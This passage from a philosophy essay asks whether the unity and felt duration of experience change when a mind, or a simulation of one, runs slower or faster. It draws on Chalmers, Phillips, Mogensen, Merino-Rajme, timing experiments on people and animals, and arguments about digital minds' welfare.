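On the process hypothesis, no such law contains a number of seconds. Each system has its own integration period w, the stretch of its own processing over which it combines earlier and later information in whatever way unity requires. The condition is

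|u₁ − u₂| ≤ w.

On the bench clock, the specious present then lasts k·w. The value of w can differ from one kind of mind to another.

A mixed version lets the process set the length up to a ceiling given by a law. The specious present lasts k·w or T on the bench clock, whichever is shorter. Suppose w is 500 ms for people and T is 10 seconds. Slowing someone down by a factor of up to 20 would then leave the unity of her experience as it was, and slowing her further would erode it. Unlike a single fixed length, this version can accommodate Dainton's suggestion that the specious present varies in length between people and between species.

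A law with a time constant of everyday size isn't absurd. A free neutron lasts a little under fifteen minutes on average, however fast or slow the processes around it are. But physicists can relate that figure to more basic constants, and nobody has done the same for the half second of the specious present.

The clock hypothesis also requires a coincidence. The brain keeps traces of recent sounds, combines them and produces reports such as "I heard three notes as one tune". How far back it can do this, w, depends on its neurons, whereas on the clock hypothesis a law sets T. If T were 5 ms, people would talk about tunes as they do now but would never have heard one. If T were an hour, they would experience an hour of music together but deny it. People's reports are therefore roughly true only if T is close to w, and the clock hypothesis does not explain why it would be.

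Natural selection can't easily explain it either. Selection acts on what animals do, and if neural processing fixes what they do, a brain whose w was poorly matched to T would have left just as many descendants. A defender could instead identify unity with a physical feature of the brain that has its own effects, which selection could act on, such as a pattern in the brain's electric field that dies away after half a second. But a computer simulating the brain would calculate the field's effects without producing the field, so the simulated listener would lack unity even at her original speed, and the problem would no longer be about speed.

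The mixed version largely avoids the coincidence, since T only has to be longer than w. But its defenders have to accept a ceiling that no human experience has reached.

### Slowing the listener by degrees

Suppose an operator slows the closed simulation from k = 1 to k = 1000 by one per cent at a time, which takes about 700 steps, and plays the three tones after each step. The listener says every time that she heard a short tune. Anyone who holds that she really did at k = 1 but not at k = 1000 has to explain when she stopped.

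Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses a similar series of small changes to defend the principle of organizational invariance. He defines a system's functional organization as a number of components, the possible states of each, and the way each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs. The principle holds that any system that shares a conscious system's organization at a fine enough grain, and is in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experience. Chalmers means this as a law of nature and accepts that exceptions are conceivable.

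In his first argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, each chip doing just what its neuron did. If the all-silicon system at the end, which he calls Robot, has no experiences, then experience either vanished suddenly at some point, perhaps when a single neuron was replaced, or faded. A sudden loss would involve a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. If experience faded, there would be someone halfway along the series, whom he calls Joe, who says at a basketball game that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow but experiences only tepid pink. Joe is rational and nothing in him is malfunctioning, yet he is completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that silicon makes no difference to experience.

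On the clock hypothesis, slowing the listener down gradually reduces how much of her stream the specious present takes in. The first one per cent of slowing removes about 5 ms of the original 500 ms. There is no sudden loss, but she does become like Joe, because she goes on saying that the notes come to her together after they have stopped doing so. Her case is in one way harder to accept than the silicon one. Chalmers allows that a system with no experience at all might make false claims about its experience, since in a sense nobody is there to be wrong. The slowed listener is conscious throughout, so she is wrong about her experience at the end of the series as well as in the middle.

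Chalmers's reply to John Searle implies that she could not know she has lost the tune and be unable to say so. For the silicon case, Searle imagined a patient who is going blind but hears his own voice report a red object in front of him. Chalmers replies that a new belief has to correspond to something in how the system works, and nothing about that has changed. The slowed machine also goes through the same states as before, so none of them could be her dismay at losing the tune.

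Slowing by a factor of a thousand could matter even if slowing by one per cent can't. Inferring otherwise would repeat the mistake in the paradox of the heap. Chalmers points out that his own argument works differently, because he allows for a continuum of cases and argues that something about those in the middle is implausible.

A defender of the clock hypothesis can reply that small mistakes about unity wouldn't be strange. Even philosophers' introspective estimates of the specious present differ by a factor of five, which suggests that people aren't good at telling how much they experience together. If k is 2, the listener's error is well within that range. At k = 1000 the reply fails, because she would be wrong about whether she had heard one note follow another at all.

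Another reply is that the principle applies to the slowed listener only because of how Chalmers defines functional organization. His definition covers which states follow which but not how long they take, so slowing her down leaves her organization unchanged. On a stricter definition that included the fact that one neuron fires 20 ms after another, her organization would change, and the principle would imply nothing about her. To apply the principle here, we would have to assume that speed is not part of organization, but a defender of the clock hypothesis holds that speed matters to experience.

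The objection based on Joe still stands after this reply, because it relies only on the claim that rational conscious beings are generally right about their own experience, not on the principle. However, all the evidence for that claim comes from beings whose brains run at roughly the same speed.

Chalmers considers speed directly in his second argument. He imagines a silicon copy of one of his own brain circuits, installed next to the original, with a switch to choose which one is in use. If the copy produced blue experiences where the original produced red ones, flipping the switch would make an apple change colour in front of him without his noticing. He finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. But the experiment doesn't work if the copy is much slower than the rest of his brain, because the two couldn't interact normally. He suggests slowing down the whole system first and then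 using the switch. That would show that a slowed brain and an equally slow silicon copy have the same experiences, but not that the brain's experiences stayed the same when it was slowed. Chalmers admits this gap, but thinks it would be "quite arbitrary" if a change of speed could invert qualia (the felt qualities of experience) when nothing else could.

This is persuasive for colour, since seeing red has no obvious connection to any number of seconds. It is less persuasive for hearing a phrase. Extensionalists think that this experience fills a stretch of time, so it isn't arbitrary for them to suppose that the length of the stretch matters.

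In a closed simulation, the speed control can also serve as Chalmers's switch. Suppose the operator moves it between k = 1 and k = 1000 every few simulated seconds, while the listener attends closely to whether she experiences the notes together. On the clock hypothesis, she keeps losing the tune and getting it back without noticing. Chalmers relies on the principle that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in her experience, so he would presumably reject the clock hypothesis for this reason as well. Its defenders have to say that the principle fails for changes of speed.

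Chalmers warns that anyone who gives up the principle cannot rule out that our colour experiences are changing all the time, since the molecular details of our brains certainly are. The corresponding worry about unity is milder. Many biochemical reactions run two to three times as fast after ten degrees of warming, or about 7 to 12 per cent faster per degree, and body temperature typically varies by up to a degree or so over a day. On the clock hypothesis, the specious present might therefore take in slightly more of a person's processing in the evening, when the body is warmer, than before dawn. A difference this small could easily have gone unnoticed.

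So the clock hypothesis survives the gradual-slowing argument, but only if its defenders accept that conscious, rational minds can be badly wrong about what they have just heard, and that the error grows with k.

### Durations and Turing machines

A supposedly quicker argument appeals to the nature of computation. The definition of a Turing machine contains no durations, so the runs at k = 1 and k = 1000 are the same computation. If the listener's mind just is that computation, whether she hears a phrase can't depend on how long any step takes.

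Mogensen discusses a version of this argument about welfare, on which a simulated life contains the same amount of felt good and bad however fast it runs. He replies that its conclusion reflects a known weakness of computational models rather than a discovery about the mind. As evidence that the weakness was already known, he cites a 1990s debate in which Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port objected to computational theories of the mind because mental processes happen in real time. They thought that an adequate theory must describe how these processes unfold in time as well as which ones occur, and that trying to add time to a model that had none was futile.

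Defenders of computational theories, among them Andy Clark, Daniel Weiskopf and Gualtiero Piccinini, answered that we can add timing to these theories by also assuming how long the brain takes over each operation. Suppose a program compares two numbers in twenty steps. From the program alone, we can predict which number a person will call larger. If we also assume that the brain takes 20 ms per step, we can predict that she will answer after 400 ms.

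Both sides accept that the bare computation leaves out something true of the mind, and experience, like the rest of mental life, takes time. Mogensen concludes, without needing to decide which side is right, that we should presume any timeless model of the basis of consciousness to be incomplete. We can't infer that time makes no difference to experience because a model leaves it out, just as we can't infer that streets are flat because a street map leaves out heights.

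This blocks the quick argument, but it doesn't support the clock hypothesis, because the process hypothesis does describe how the process unfolds in time, as van Gelder and Port require. It implies that the specious present lasts k·w on the bench clock, and we need to know how long each step takes to work that out.

In the example of the two numbers, how long each step takes affects the person's reaction time but not which number she picks. Defenders of the two hypotheses can agree that the length of the specious present on the bench clock is like the reaction time. They disagree about how much of the listener's stream the specious present covers. On the process hypothesis, this amount is the same at every speed, like the number the person picks, while on the clock hypothesis it depends on the speed. Adding step times to the model lets us state both hypotheses but gives no reason to choose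 between them.

The same is true of the approach that van Gelder and Port favour, which describes the mind as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change continuously and affect one another. If x stands for all those quantities, an equation gives their rate of change:

dx/dt = f(x).

For a uniformly slowed mind, it becomes

dx/dt = f(x)/k.

Both equations include time and the difference in speed, but k affects only how fast the system moves along its curve through the space of possible states. Someone who thinks the mind is a dynamical system still has to decide whether hearing a phrase depends only on the curve or also on the speed.

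### Two brains, one twice as fast

We can try to answer the question without any model of the mind. Suppose two brains go through the same events, but one takes half the time. Its signals travel along its nerves twice as fast, and the gaps between firings are half as long. Both brains hear the same tune, played at double speed to the faster one. It is very natural to think that they have the same experience of the tune, and that the faster brain has it in half the time.

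This argument avoids the weakness of the Turing machine argument, since it doesn't depend on what a formal definition omits. But it's unclear in what sense the two brains go through the same events. If every particle in a brain moved along its usual path twice as fast, its kinetic energy and the forces needed to keep it on that path would both be four times as great. No real brain could do this, because temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of this motion, and a brain normally at 310 kelvin would have to be at 1240 kelvin, which is above the melting point of aluminium.

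The fast brain therefore has to match the ordinary one at some higher level. Its neurons might be of a different kind, with the same connections and the same pattern of firing at twice the rate. But the claim that this match is enough for the same experience is very close to Chalmers's principle, with speed not counted as part of a brain's organization. The argument has the same gap as the others, because a defender of the clock hypothesis will say that the brains still differ in speed and that speed matters.

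It is fair to ask defenders of the clock hypothesis why clock time matters. All the fast brain's timekeeping processes run at double speed, so nothing inside it detects that processing which normally takes a second took half a second. Yet on the clock hypothesis, its specious present takes in twice as much of the tune. Its experience would then depend on how long its processes take relative to a fixed duration that nothing in the brain measures. This is possible, since neutron decay depends on clock time even though a neutron contains no clock. But neutron decay produces detectable particles, while a wider specious present would leave no detectable sign.

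Mogensen's criticism of timeless models also applies here if the only reason for thinking that the brains have the same experience is that we described them as a series of events and left out the durations. It doesn't apply to someone who simply finds it obvious that the brains have the same experience, because she isn't relying on a model, but she hasn't given a defender of the clock hypothesis any reason to agree.

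### Fast eyes and adjustable ears

Nervous systems differ in speed, so one might hope to settle the matter by observation. The most common measure of their speed is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. Mogensen gives it as about 60 flickers per second (60 Hz) for people, 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 Hz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. The table shows how long an animal's specious present would be if a person's were 500 ms and the length shrank in proportion to the duration of one flicker at the fusion frequency.

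| | Flicker-fusion rate | One flicker at that rate | Specious present, if it shrinks in proportion | Specious present, if a law fixes it at 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 Hz | 17 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 Hz | 7 ms | 205 ms | 500 ms |
| Honeybees, dragonflies, flies | 200–350 Hz | 3–5 ms | 86–150 ms | 500 ms |

The flicker rates were measured, but the last two columns are extrapolations. Nobody knows how long a flycatcher's specious present is, or whether a bee has one.

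We can't use flicker fusion to determine whether clock time or the process sets the length of the specious present, because it concerns the shortest gap an animal can detect, and the specious present is the longest stretch it experiences together. The two needn't vary together even in one person. People can hear two clicks as distinct when they are only 2 to 3 ms apart, whereas a light flickering at 60 Hz already looks steady. If the specious present shrank in proportion to the shortest detectable gap, it would be several times shorter in hearing than in vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is reasonable to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that any difference in its length between the senses is small compared with the length itself.

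A fly's nervous system is not simply a faster human one, because a uniform speed-up would change every measurement by the same factor. Assassin flies need 6 to 9 ms to process an image and prepare a response, while a person's light receptors need 30 to 60 ms just to begin signalling to the brain. A 2020 report from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares welfare across species, cites startle reflexes as fast as 5 ms in some flies, while people take 30 to 50 ms to blink at a puff of air. These figures make the flies about three to ten times as fast, depending on which measurements we compare. The report also notes that small muscles move faster than large ones, which helps explain why the smallest land mammals react about 17 times as fast as the largest. An animal can therefore react faster without its experience being any different.

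Even the human visual system has no single speed. Rethink Priorities quotes the vision researcher Alex Holcombe, who contrasts a video camera, whose frame rate sets one limit on what it can capture, with human vision, whose mechanisms have different limits. A defender of the process hypothesis therefore needs to say which mechanism's integration period is w. The choice makes no difference in a uniformly rescaled mind, because all the periods change by the same factor, but it can completely change the result of a comparison between species.

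Work by Saillant and Simmons from 1998, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a bat can change the span of time covered by the "sensory window" of its echolocation. This would be useful because an echo's delay depends on distance. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so an echo returns from an insect 3.4 metres away after 20 ms, and from one 34 cm away after 2 ms. Michael Lockwood suggested that people's specious presents might change length in a similar way, and used the idea to explain why the world seems to slow down in emergencies.

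If a bat's window were its specious present, it would count against a law that fixes one length for every mind at every moment. The mixed version could still be true, because a bat could adjust its window below the ceiling. But the window helps the bat interpret echoes, and the delays it has to cover are much shorter than half a second. A bat might combine a call and its echo into a judgement of distance without experiencing the two sounds as a succession. The example also doesn't show what happens when a mind changes speed, since the rest of the bat's brain runs as before.

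### Fever and cooling

Temperature comes closer to changing the speed of a single nervous system. In 1933, the American physiologist Hudson Hoagland reported an experiment on his wife, who had influenza. He asked her to count to sixty at what felt like one number per second. The higher her temperature, the sooner she finished, and at the height of the fever she took under forty seconds. He inferred that people judge time by a chemical process in the brain that heat speeds up. John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak reviewed the later experiments in 1995 and found that people's sense of time ran faster in almost all the studies that raised their body temperature. A smaller number of studies found that it ran slower when the body was cooler than normal.

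The pacemaker-accumulator model, which Arstila (2017) describes, offers a simple explanation. A pacemaker in the brain gives off pulses, an accumulator collects them while a person is timing something, and she estimates the duration from the total. If fever makes the pacemaker run 1.2 times as fast, she collects a minute's worth of pulses in 50 seconds. Arstila adds that other factors distort these estimates, including the size and speed of the stimulus and the person's age, personality and attention.

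This isn't direct evidence about unity. Mrs Hoagland was judging a minute, which is five times as long as even James's estimate of the specious present. She had to keep count, but she didn't have to experience the first number together with the tenth. Someone could have a fast pacemaker and an ordinary specious present, or the reverse.

A fever isn't a uniform rescaling either, because heat speeds up some processes much more than others, and a uniform rescaling would preserve the ratios between them. Ion channels in a nerve cell's membrane typically open and close about three times as fast with ten degrees of warming, whereas the flow of ions through an open channel increases by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.5. A fever of two degrees would therefore speed up the opening and closing by about 25 per cent but increase the flow by only 5 to 8 per cent.

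In 2008, Michael Long and Michale Fee slowed the song of zebra finches while keeping its timing ratios largely intact. They cooled HVC, a forebrain region that helps to produce song, and the song slowed by up to 45 per cent. Individual sounds and longer sequences both stretched, as did the song on every other timescale, and its acoustic structure changed only slightly. They saw no effect on the song's timing when they cooled RA, a region that receives signals from HVC, and concluded that activity within HVC helps to control the timing.

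A song that stretches but keeps its shape is a good small-scale model of the three tones in a slowed simulation. However, the experiment slowed only one part of the bird's brain. Its ears and the rest of its brain worked at their usual speed, so the bird heard its own song roughly as we would hear a slowed recording. The experiment also concerns how a bird produces a sequence, and a system such as a music box can produce a sequence without experiencing any of it as a whole.

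### What an experiment would have to find

Suppose researchers could safely cool a person's whole brain by a few degrees, then measure the fastest flicker she can see, the longest gap between taps at which she still feels the cutaneous rabbit, and the longest phrase she says comes to her as a whole. If the first two changed by a tenth and the last stayed at 500 ms, the result would seem to support the clock hypothesis, but temperature compensation would explain it more simply. The daily body clocks of many animals and plants keep nearly the same period at different temperatures because some of their reactions compensate for others. The brain might keep the span of its specious present stable in the same way, in which case the span would still depend on a process, but one that temperature barely affects.

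If the longest phrase stretched along with the other limits, this would be evidence that the brain's processing determines what people *report* about unity, which defenders of the clock hypothesis already accept. In a perfectly uniform slowdown, reports would stretch in step with everything else whether or not unity did. So the closer the experiment comes to a uniform slowdown, the less it can distinguish between the hypotheses.

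A comparison between very different nervous systems would be more informative. If people, flycatchers and bees all combined successive sounds over the same half second, even though their nervous systems run at different speeds, one natural explanation would be that a law of nature fixes the length. On the process hypothesis, the match would be a coincidence unless all three species had some practical need for the same span. If the spans differed widely, a law could not fix a single length, but it could still set a maximum.

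Animals can't say whether they experienced two notes together, so the experimenter would need a behavioural test. She might train a bird to peck when a high note follows a low one, and then lengthen the gap until the bird fails. But the bird could pass by remembering the low note after it had dropped out of experience, just as people hearing the third of three slow claps remember the earlier ones. To rule this out, she would have to know which way of holding on to a note makes it part of present experience, and extensionalists and retentionalists disagree about this.

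## Whether a slowed experience would feel longer

Suppose the process sets the length of the specious present, so that a listener slowed a thousandfold still hears the three tones as one phrase. We still don't know how long the phrase feels to her. It might feel as long as it did at the original speed, or a thousand times longer. Or there might be no way to compare how long it feels to her with how long it felt to the original listener.

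Her own estimate can't settle this, because it is the same at every speed and could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* adds that some subjects, perhaps including many animals, can't judge their experiences at all. Psychologists try to measure the feeling by asking people how fast time seems to pass. Mogensen reports that for tones of up to half a minute, people's answers were unrelated to their estimates of how long the tones lasted. But such questions only reveal whether time feels unusually fast or slow, and it presumably feels neither to a mind that has always run slowly.

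Mogensen therefore suggests an indirect method, which is to find out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down for her and then ask whether minds differ in the same respect. Theorists disagree about what changes.

### Measuring events against thought

In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) starts from a problem for his naive view, which implies that an experience lasts as long as its object seems to. A rock climber falls for one second and says afterwards that the fall seemed to last much longer. If she experienced it as lasting ten seconds, the view implies that her experience of falling went on for nine seconds after she hit the ground, even though she might have lost consciousness on landing.

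Phillips replies that the climber didn't experience the fall as lasting ten seconds. On his account, people are aware of events alongside their own thinking, imagining and remembering, and an event feels long when a lot of this activity accompanies it. Her thoughts raced, so one second of falling contained as much thought as several ordinary seconds, though her experience of the fall still lasted one second.

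Phillips's main evidence is interviews that Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti published in the 1970s with people who had survived accidents and other dangers. Of those who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent reported that time had passed differently, almost always more slowly, and 68 per cent reported that their thoughts had speeded up. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said, "It seemed like five minutes before the car came to a stop." Many people reported both a slower world and a faster mind. If experience presented absolute durations, people who saw the world slow down should have felt their thoughts run at the usual pace. Phillips thinks that they experienced only the speed of their thoughts relative to the world. They describe this as a slower world or a faster mind, depending on whether they take their usual rate of thinking or the world's usual rate of change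 as the standard.

These are memories of terrifying events, so they may be unreliable. In a milder experiment from 1961, people moving towards or away from a precipice had to say when they thought five seconds had passed. Those moving towards it said so after 3.37 seconds on average, and those moving away after 4.22.

Phillips's *Attention to the Passage of Time* (2012) applies the same idea to ordinary timing. Subjects in a 1976 experiment dealt cards for 42 seconds and then estimated how long they had spent. Those who dealt into a single pile guessed 53 seconds on average, those who sorted by colour 43, and those who sorted by suit 31. Psychologists usually say that harder tasks draw attention away from the passage of time. Phillips objects that it's unclear what attending to the passage of time would be. It can't be attending to change, since people who watched a beaker of water for 270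 seconds tended to experience the time as shorter if the water boiled. He suggests that people measure an interval by how much conscious thought accompanies it, and that a demanding task leaves less room for thought. This would explain why doing mental arithmetic while timing something makes people worse at both, whereas a perceptual or motor task interferes only with the timing.

According to Mogensen, Arstila thinks that people notice their own speed indirectly, through how quickly they can shift attention, react or begin a new action. Prosser thinks that perception represents what a person could do in a given interval, so an event feels longer when the person could do more during it.

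We can work out what these theories imply for a slowed mind. Let r be the amount of thought a person has per second at her original speed, and D the length of an event. The event is accompanied by an amount rD of thought. In a closed simulation slowed by a factor of k, the event lasts kD and thought proceeds at r/k per second, so the amount is

(r/k) × kD = rD.

The slowed listener therefore does as much thinking during the phrase as she did before. If she could tap three times or shift her attention twice during it, she still can. On all three theories, the phrase feels as long as it did at the original speed.

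Christopher Peacocke imagines a Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as here. Phillips accepts the corresponding verdict about this case, that Oscar on Earth and his counterpart Fast Oscar have exactly the same experience of duration, whereas Peacocke uses it to argue the opposite. In a later chapter that Phillips summarises, Peacocke also rejects the idea that people on a slowed Earth could function and feel just as we do while their perceptions represented different durations. If Peacocke is right and the slowed listener's perceptions represent longer durations than the original's, her experience must feel different in some way, but it doesn't follow that the phrase feels exactly k times as long.

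The result is different for a slowed mind in an ordinary world, because the event still lasts D but the amount of thought is only rD/k. At k = 2, events feel half as long. Geoffrey Lee discusses the opposite case, a person whose neural processes all speed up, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Temporal Experience* (2017). Intuitively, she would experience events as we experience slower ones, so a handshake that seems to last one second to us might seem to last two seconds to her. At least one of us would then be wrong about the handshake, although neither perceives it badly. We can avoid this by saying that each of us perceives how long the handshake lasts relative to our own inner processes, but Phillips reports that Lee finds serious difficulties with that proposal too, and is left with a puzzle.

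Mogensen, following Lee and Prosser, raises the difficulty that thought has no natural unit. Comparing how much a person and a hummingbird think in a second might be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. If so, we may be unable to compare how long events feel to them. This difficulty doesn't arise for the slowed listener and the original, because they have the same thoughts in the same order. We can match the thoughts one by one without measuring how much thought each involves.

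### Changing speed between two tones

In a footnote credited to Lee, Phillips says that cases in which someone gradually speeds up without losing consciousness need more careful thought. An abrupt change makes the problem clearer. Suppose that a listener in a closed simulation hears two tones, and an operator halves the simulation's speed after the first. By a clock outside the simulation, the first tone lasts 150 ms and the second 300 ms. The same amount of thought accompanies each tone, so the listener says that they were equally long, even though her hearing of the second lasted twice as long as her hearing of the first.

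If the tones also *sound* equally long to her, then experiences of unequal length present their objects as equal, which is a counterexample to the naive view. Phillips can't put the comparison down to memory, as he does with judgements about absolute durations, because the tones are close enough together for her to hear both within one specious present. He could say that each hearing lasts exactly as long as the thought that accompanies it, and that this is the only match that matters. But then he would have to give up the claim that the durations of the two hearings stand in the same ratio as the durations the tones seem to have. Or he could say that the second tone sounds twice as long and she doesn't notice, but that conflicts with his claim that people are always in a position to know what their experience is like.

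Slowing or speeding up a mind by a constant factor hides this problem, because the ratios between the lengths of its experiences stay the same. Dainton's extensionalism allows an experience's actual length to differ from its felt length, so he can say that the two tones sound equally long.

### Counting units of experience

Merino-Rajme (2014), in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, proposes a different measure. She thinks experience comes in units called quanta. Each quantum presents a tightly unified arrangement of qualities, corresponds to a specious present, and feels one unit long. A long event feels as long as the number of quanta that the person's experience of it seems to contain, and a brief event feels as long as the share of a quantum it seems to take up. If a quantum lasts 500 ms, the 450 ms phrase feels 0.9 units long and a ten-second pain feels 20 units long. The nineteenth-century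 biologist Karl Ernst von Baer similarly thought that people measure time in nature by how quickly their moments of experience follow one another.

Some evidence suggests that experience comes in separate units. Wagon wheels can appear to turn backwards in films because a camera takes separate pictures, and people can see the same effect when they watch a spinning disc in steady light. In an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues, which Mogensen describes, people watched a stream of vertical lines, some of them offset in opposite directions. Two opposite offsets cancelled each other in experience if they occurred within 450 ms. But when offsets occurred at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two cancelled, though the third came just 160 ms after the second. The brain seems to have processed the lines in one window that closed at about 450 ms and then opened another. The psychologist Peter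 White reviewed the evidence for separate units in 2018 and found it unpersuasive.

Giovanna Mioni and colleagues (2020) tested the link with duration more directly. They applied weak alternating currents to people's scalps to speed up or slow down the alpha rhythm, an oscillation of 8 to 12 cycles per second that some researchers think sets the frame rate of perception. People learned the length of a target stimulus and then said whether other stimuli lasted as long. Mogensen reports that people judged durations to be longer when the rhythm was faster and shorter when it was slower. We would expect this if people measured time in cycles, because a 450 ms phrase spans 4.5 cycles at 10 per second and 5.4 at 12. But the experiment measured judgements rather than feelings. It also targeted one rhythm, whereas uniform slowing stretches the rhythm and the phrase together. At k = 1000, a 10 Hz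 alpha rhythm takes 100 seconds per cycle, and the phrase still spans 4.5 cycles.

If emergencies feel long because people experience more frames per second, people should also be able to see faster changes than usual during them. Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman (2007) tested people's vision during frightening free falls and found no such improvement. They concluded that the apparent slowing of time happens in memory, not perception. Phillips replies that they assume the apparent length of an event depends on how fine a sequence the eye can resolve. On his own account, thought speeds up in an emergency but vision needn't, so the result is unsurprising. The result counts against using frame rate to explain why emergencies feel long, but frame rate could still matter in other cases.

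Whether the phrase feels longer to the slowed listener depends on whether quanta lengthen with the slowdown. If they do, the phrase still takes up 0.9 of a quantum and feels as long as before. If a law of nature fixes every quantum at half a second on the bench clock, the 450-second phrase contains 900 quanta and feels a thousand times longer. But Merino-Rajme thinks people form impressions of roughly how many quanta have gone by. The brain presumably forms these impressions, and if so, the simulation goes through the same steps at every speed and the listener can't get the impression that 900 quanta have passed.

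Because consciousness doesn't seem to us to come in pieces, Mogensen suggests dropping this part of the theory and saying that the number of quanta determines felt duration whether or not anyone notices them. The phrase could then feel a thousand times longer, but only in a sense that makes no difference to anything the listener thinks or does. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that defends the importance of felt time, objects that extra frames without extra processing would only sharpen an experience, as a higher frame rate sharpens a film without lengthening it. It concludes that frame rate matters to felt duration only when it changes with the speed of thought.

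Merino-Rajme argues in *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* that time flies when we are absorbed in music because absorbed attention fragments felt time. Music can't simply be distracting us from time, because listening to it involves experiencing time. Uniform slowing would leave the pattern of attention unchanged, so it should leave any fragmentation unchanged too.

### Felt duration as clock duration

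A simpler theory is that an experience feels as long as it lasts. On this theory, the slowed phrase would feel 450 seconds long, because it lasts 450 seconds.

The oddball effect poses a problem for this theory even at ordinary speed. When people see a series of identical black circles, each lasting 1,050 ms, and then a red one lasting 800 ms, the red one seems as long as the others. If that is because the experiences are equally long, the experience of the red circle outlasts the circle by 250 ms. Lee objects that later experiences would then have to lag behind the events experienced. After forty red circles, the viewer would be ten seconds behind. Phillips points out that the experiences of the black circles might instead be shorter than the circles, because the brain responds less and less to repetition, in which case there is no lag. Nobody has measured either experience directly, so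 the oddball effect doesn't refute the theory.

Michael Pelczar denies any link between the duration an experience has and the duration it presents. As Phillips summarises his view, an experience can present a duration without having one, just as it can present a shape without having one. If so, we can't tell how long the slowed phrase feels from how long it lasts.

The table shows how long the phrase feels under each theory, compared with the original. It uses k = 2, where the difference between a slowed world and an ordinary one is easy to see.

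| What felt duration depends on | Listener and world both slowed | Only the listener slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanying thought | The same | Half as long |
| Possible actions | The same | Half as long |
| Number of quanta, if they scale | The same | Half as long |
| Number of quanta, if a law fixes their length | Twice as long | The same |
| Duration on the bench clock | Twice as long | The same |

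In an ordinary world, the slowed listener would say that everything was happening too fast. The theories in the first three rows fit this report, while the others imply that she is wrong about her own experience. In a closed simulation she would notice no difference, which also fits the first three. Anyone who thinks that people usually know how long their experiences feel therefore has a reason to prefer those three theories. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that felt duration can differ from every judgement about it.

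### Running longer and running slower

The theories in the first two rows have trouble with a mind that doesn't think or act. Mogensen imagines an almost memoryless mind in steady pain, for one second in one case and two in the other. This mind has no thoughts or possible actions against which to measure its pain, so if felt duration consisted in a relation to thought or action, neither pain would have any. Anyone who agrees with Mogensen that the two-second pain is worse therefore has to either measure felt duration differently or accept that something other than felt duration makes a pain worse.

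Running this mind longer is different from running it slower. Its specious present lasts a few milliseconds in both of Mogensen's cases. If it lasts 4 ms, the one-second pain contains 250 specious presents laid end to end, and the two-second pain contains 500. A copy of the first mind run at half speed would also be in pain for two seconds, but if its specious present stretches in proportion, that pain would contain 250, each lasting 8 ms. Moment by moment, the slowed pain and the longer pain match the original equally well.

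The table shows this calculation for a ten-second pain in someone whose specious present is half a second. For the momentary or very brief experiences of a retentionalist theory, it uses Grush's figure of one new perceptual estimate every 20 ms.

| | Original | Run for twice as long | Run at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length on the bench clock | 10 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Length on the simulated clock | 10 s | 20 s | 10 s |
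| Specious presents end to end, if they scale | 20 | 40 | 20, each lasting 1 s |
| Specious presents end to end, if a law fixes them at half a second | 20 | 40 | 40, each with half the processing |
| Grush's estimates | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

Running the person for twice as long doubles every figure, so the judgement that a longer pain is worse equally supports measuring pain by the clock and measuring it by the number of specious presents. The two measures disagree only about the slowed pain. Someone who thinks speed is irrelevant can therefore accept Mogensen's verdict and say that two pains are equally bad only if they also contain the same amount of processing. The slowed pain meets this condition and the longer one doesn't. But the condition assumes that processing is the right measure, which someone who measures pain by the clock denies.

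The count also works if specious presents overlap. On Dainton's view they do, and about thirty noticeably different ones begin each second, which gives roughly 300, 600 and 300.

If there is an instantaneous experience at every moment, counting experiences can't distinguish the three pains, since they all contain equally many instants. A retentionalist can instead count the contents needed to present a whole pain without overlap. If each momentary experience presents the last half second of processing, the original and slowed pains each take 20 and the longer one takes 40. This gives the same figures, but only because the retentionalist has measured contents in terms of the mind's own processing.

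One reader who replied to Mogensen's forum post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* supposes that time comes in smallest steps, which would make instants countable. He thinks there is one state of mind for every step, so a person slowed to half speed goes through twice as many states and twice as much pain. Mogensen answers that a single experience might take up many steps, in which case stretching it over more of them needn't produce more experiences.

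Measuring a steady pain by the amount of processing runs into a problem if nothing in the mind changes during the pain. Slowing a mind divides the rate of every change in it by k, so if all the rates are zero, slowing it makes no difference. Running the mind for two seconds at full speed is then exactly the same event as running one second's worth of it at half speed, which also takes two seconds. The two must contain the same amount of pain, but the measure would count half as much in the second. To keep the measure, one has to say that a completely static mind can't be in pain. This is fairly plausible. Brian O'Shaughnessy, whom Phillips quotes, thought that even the unchanging perception of a motionless scene is a process that constantly renews itself. In a brain, a steady pain requires neurons to keep firing, so running the brain for longer adds firings, but running it more slowly doesn't.

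### Whether a slower pain is a worse one

Most of the writing on felt duration and speed concerns welfare. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that when the length of an experience matters morally, the relevant length is subjective. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2021) rely on the same idea in arguing that digital minds could one day have most of the welfare in the world. Electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons. A simulated person running a million times faster than we do would live through eighty years in about 42 minutes. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, those minutes could matter as much as an ordinary lifetime, but if clock time is the measure, no pain in that life lasts longer than 42 minutes.

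Slowing reverses the effect. At k = 1000, a ten-second headache lasts two hours and 47 minutes by the clock. If its badness depends on how long it lasts by the clock, a kind operator should run minds in pain as fast as possible and happy minds as slowly as possible. Many people will find this absurd, since nobody in the simulation could tell that the speed had changed.

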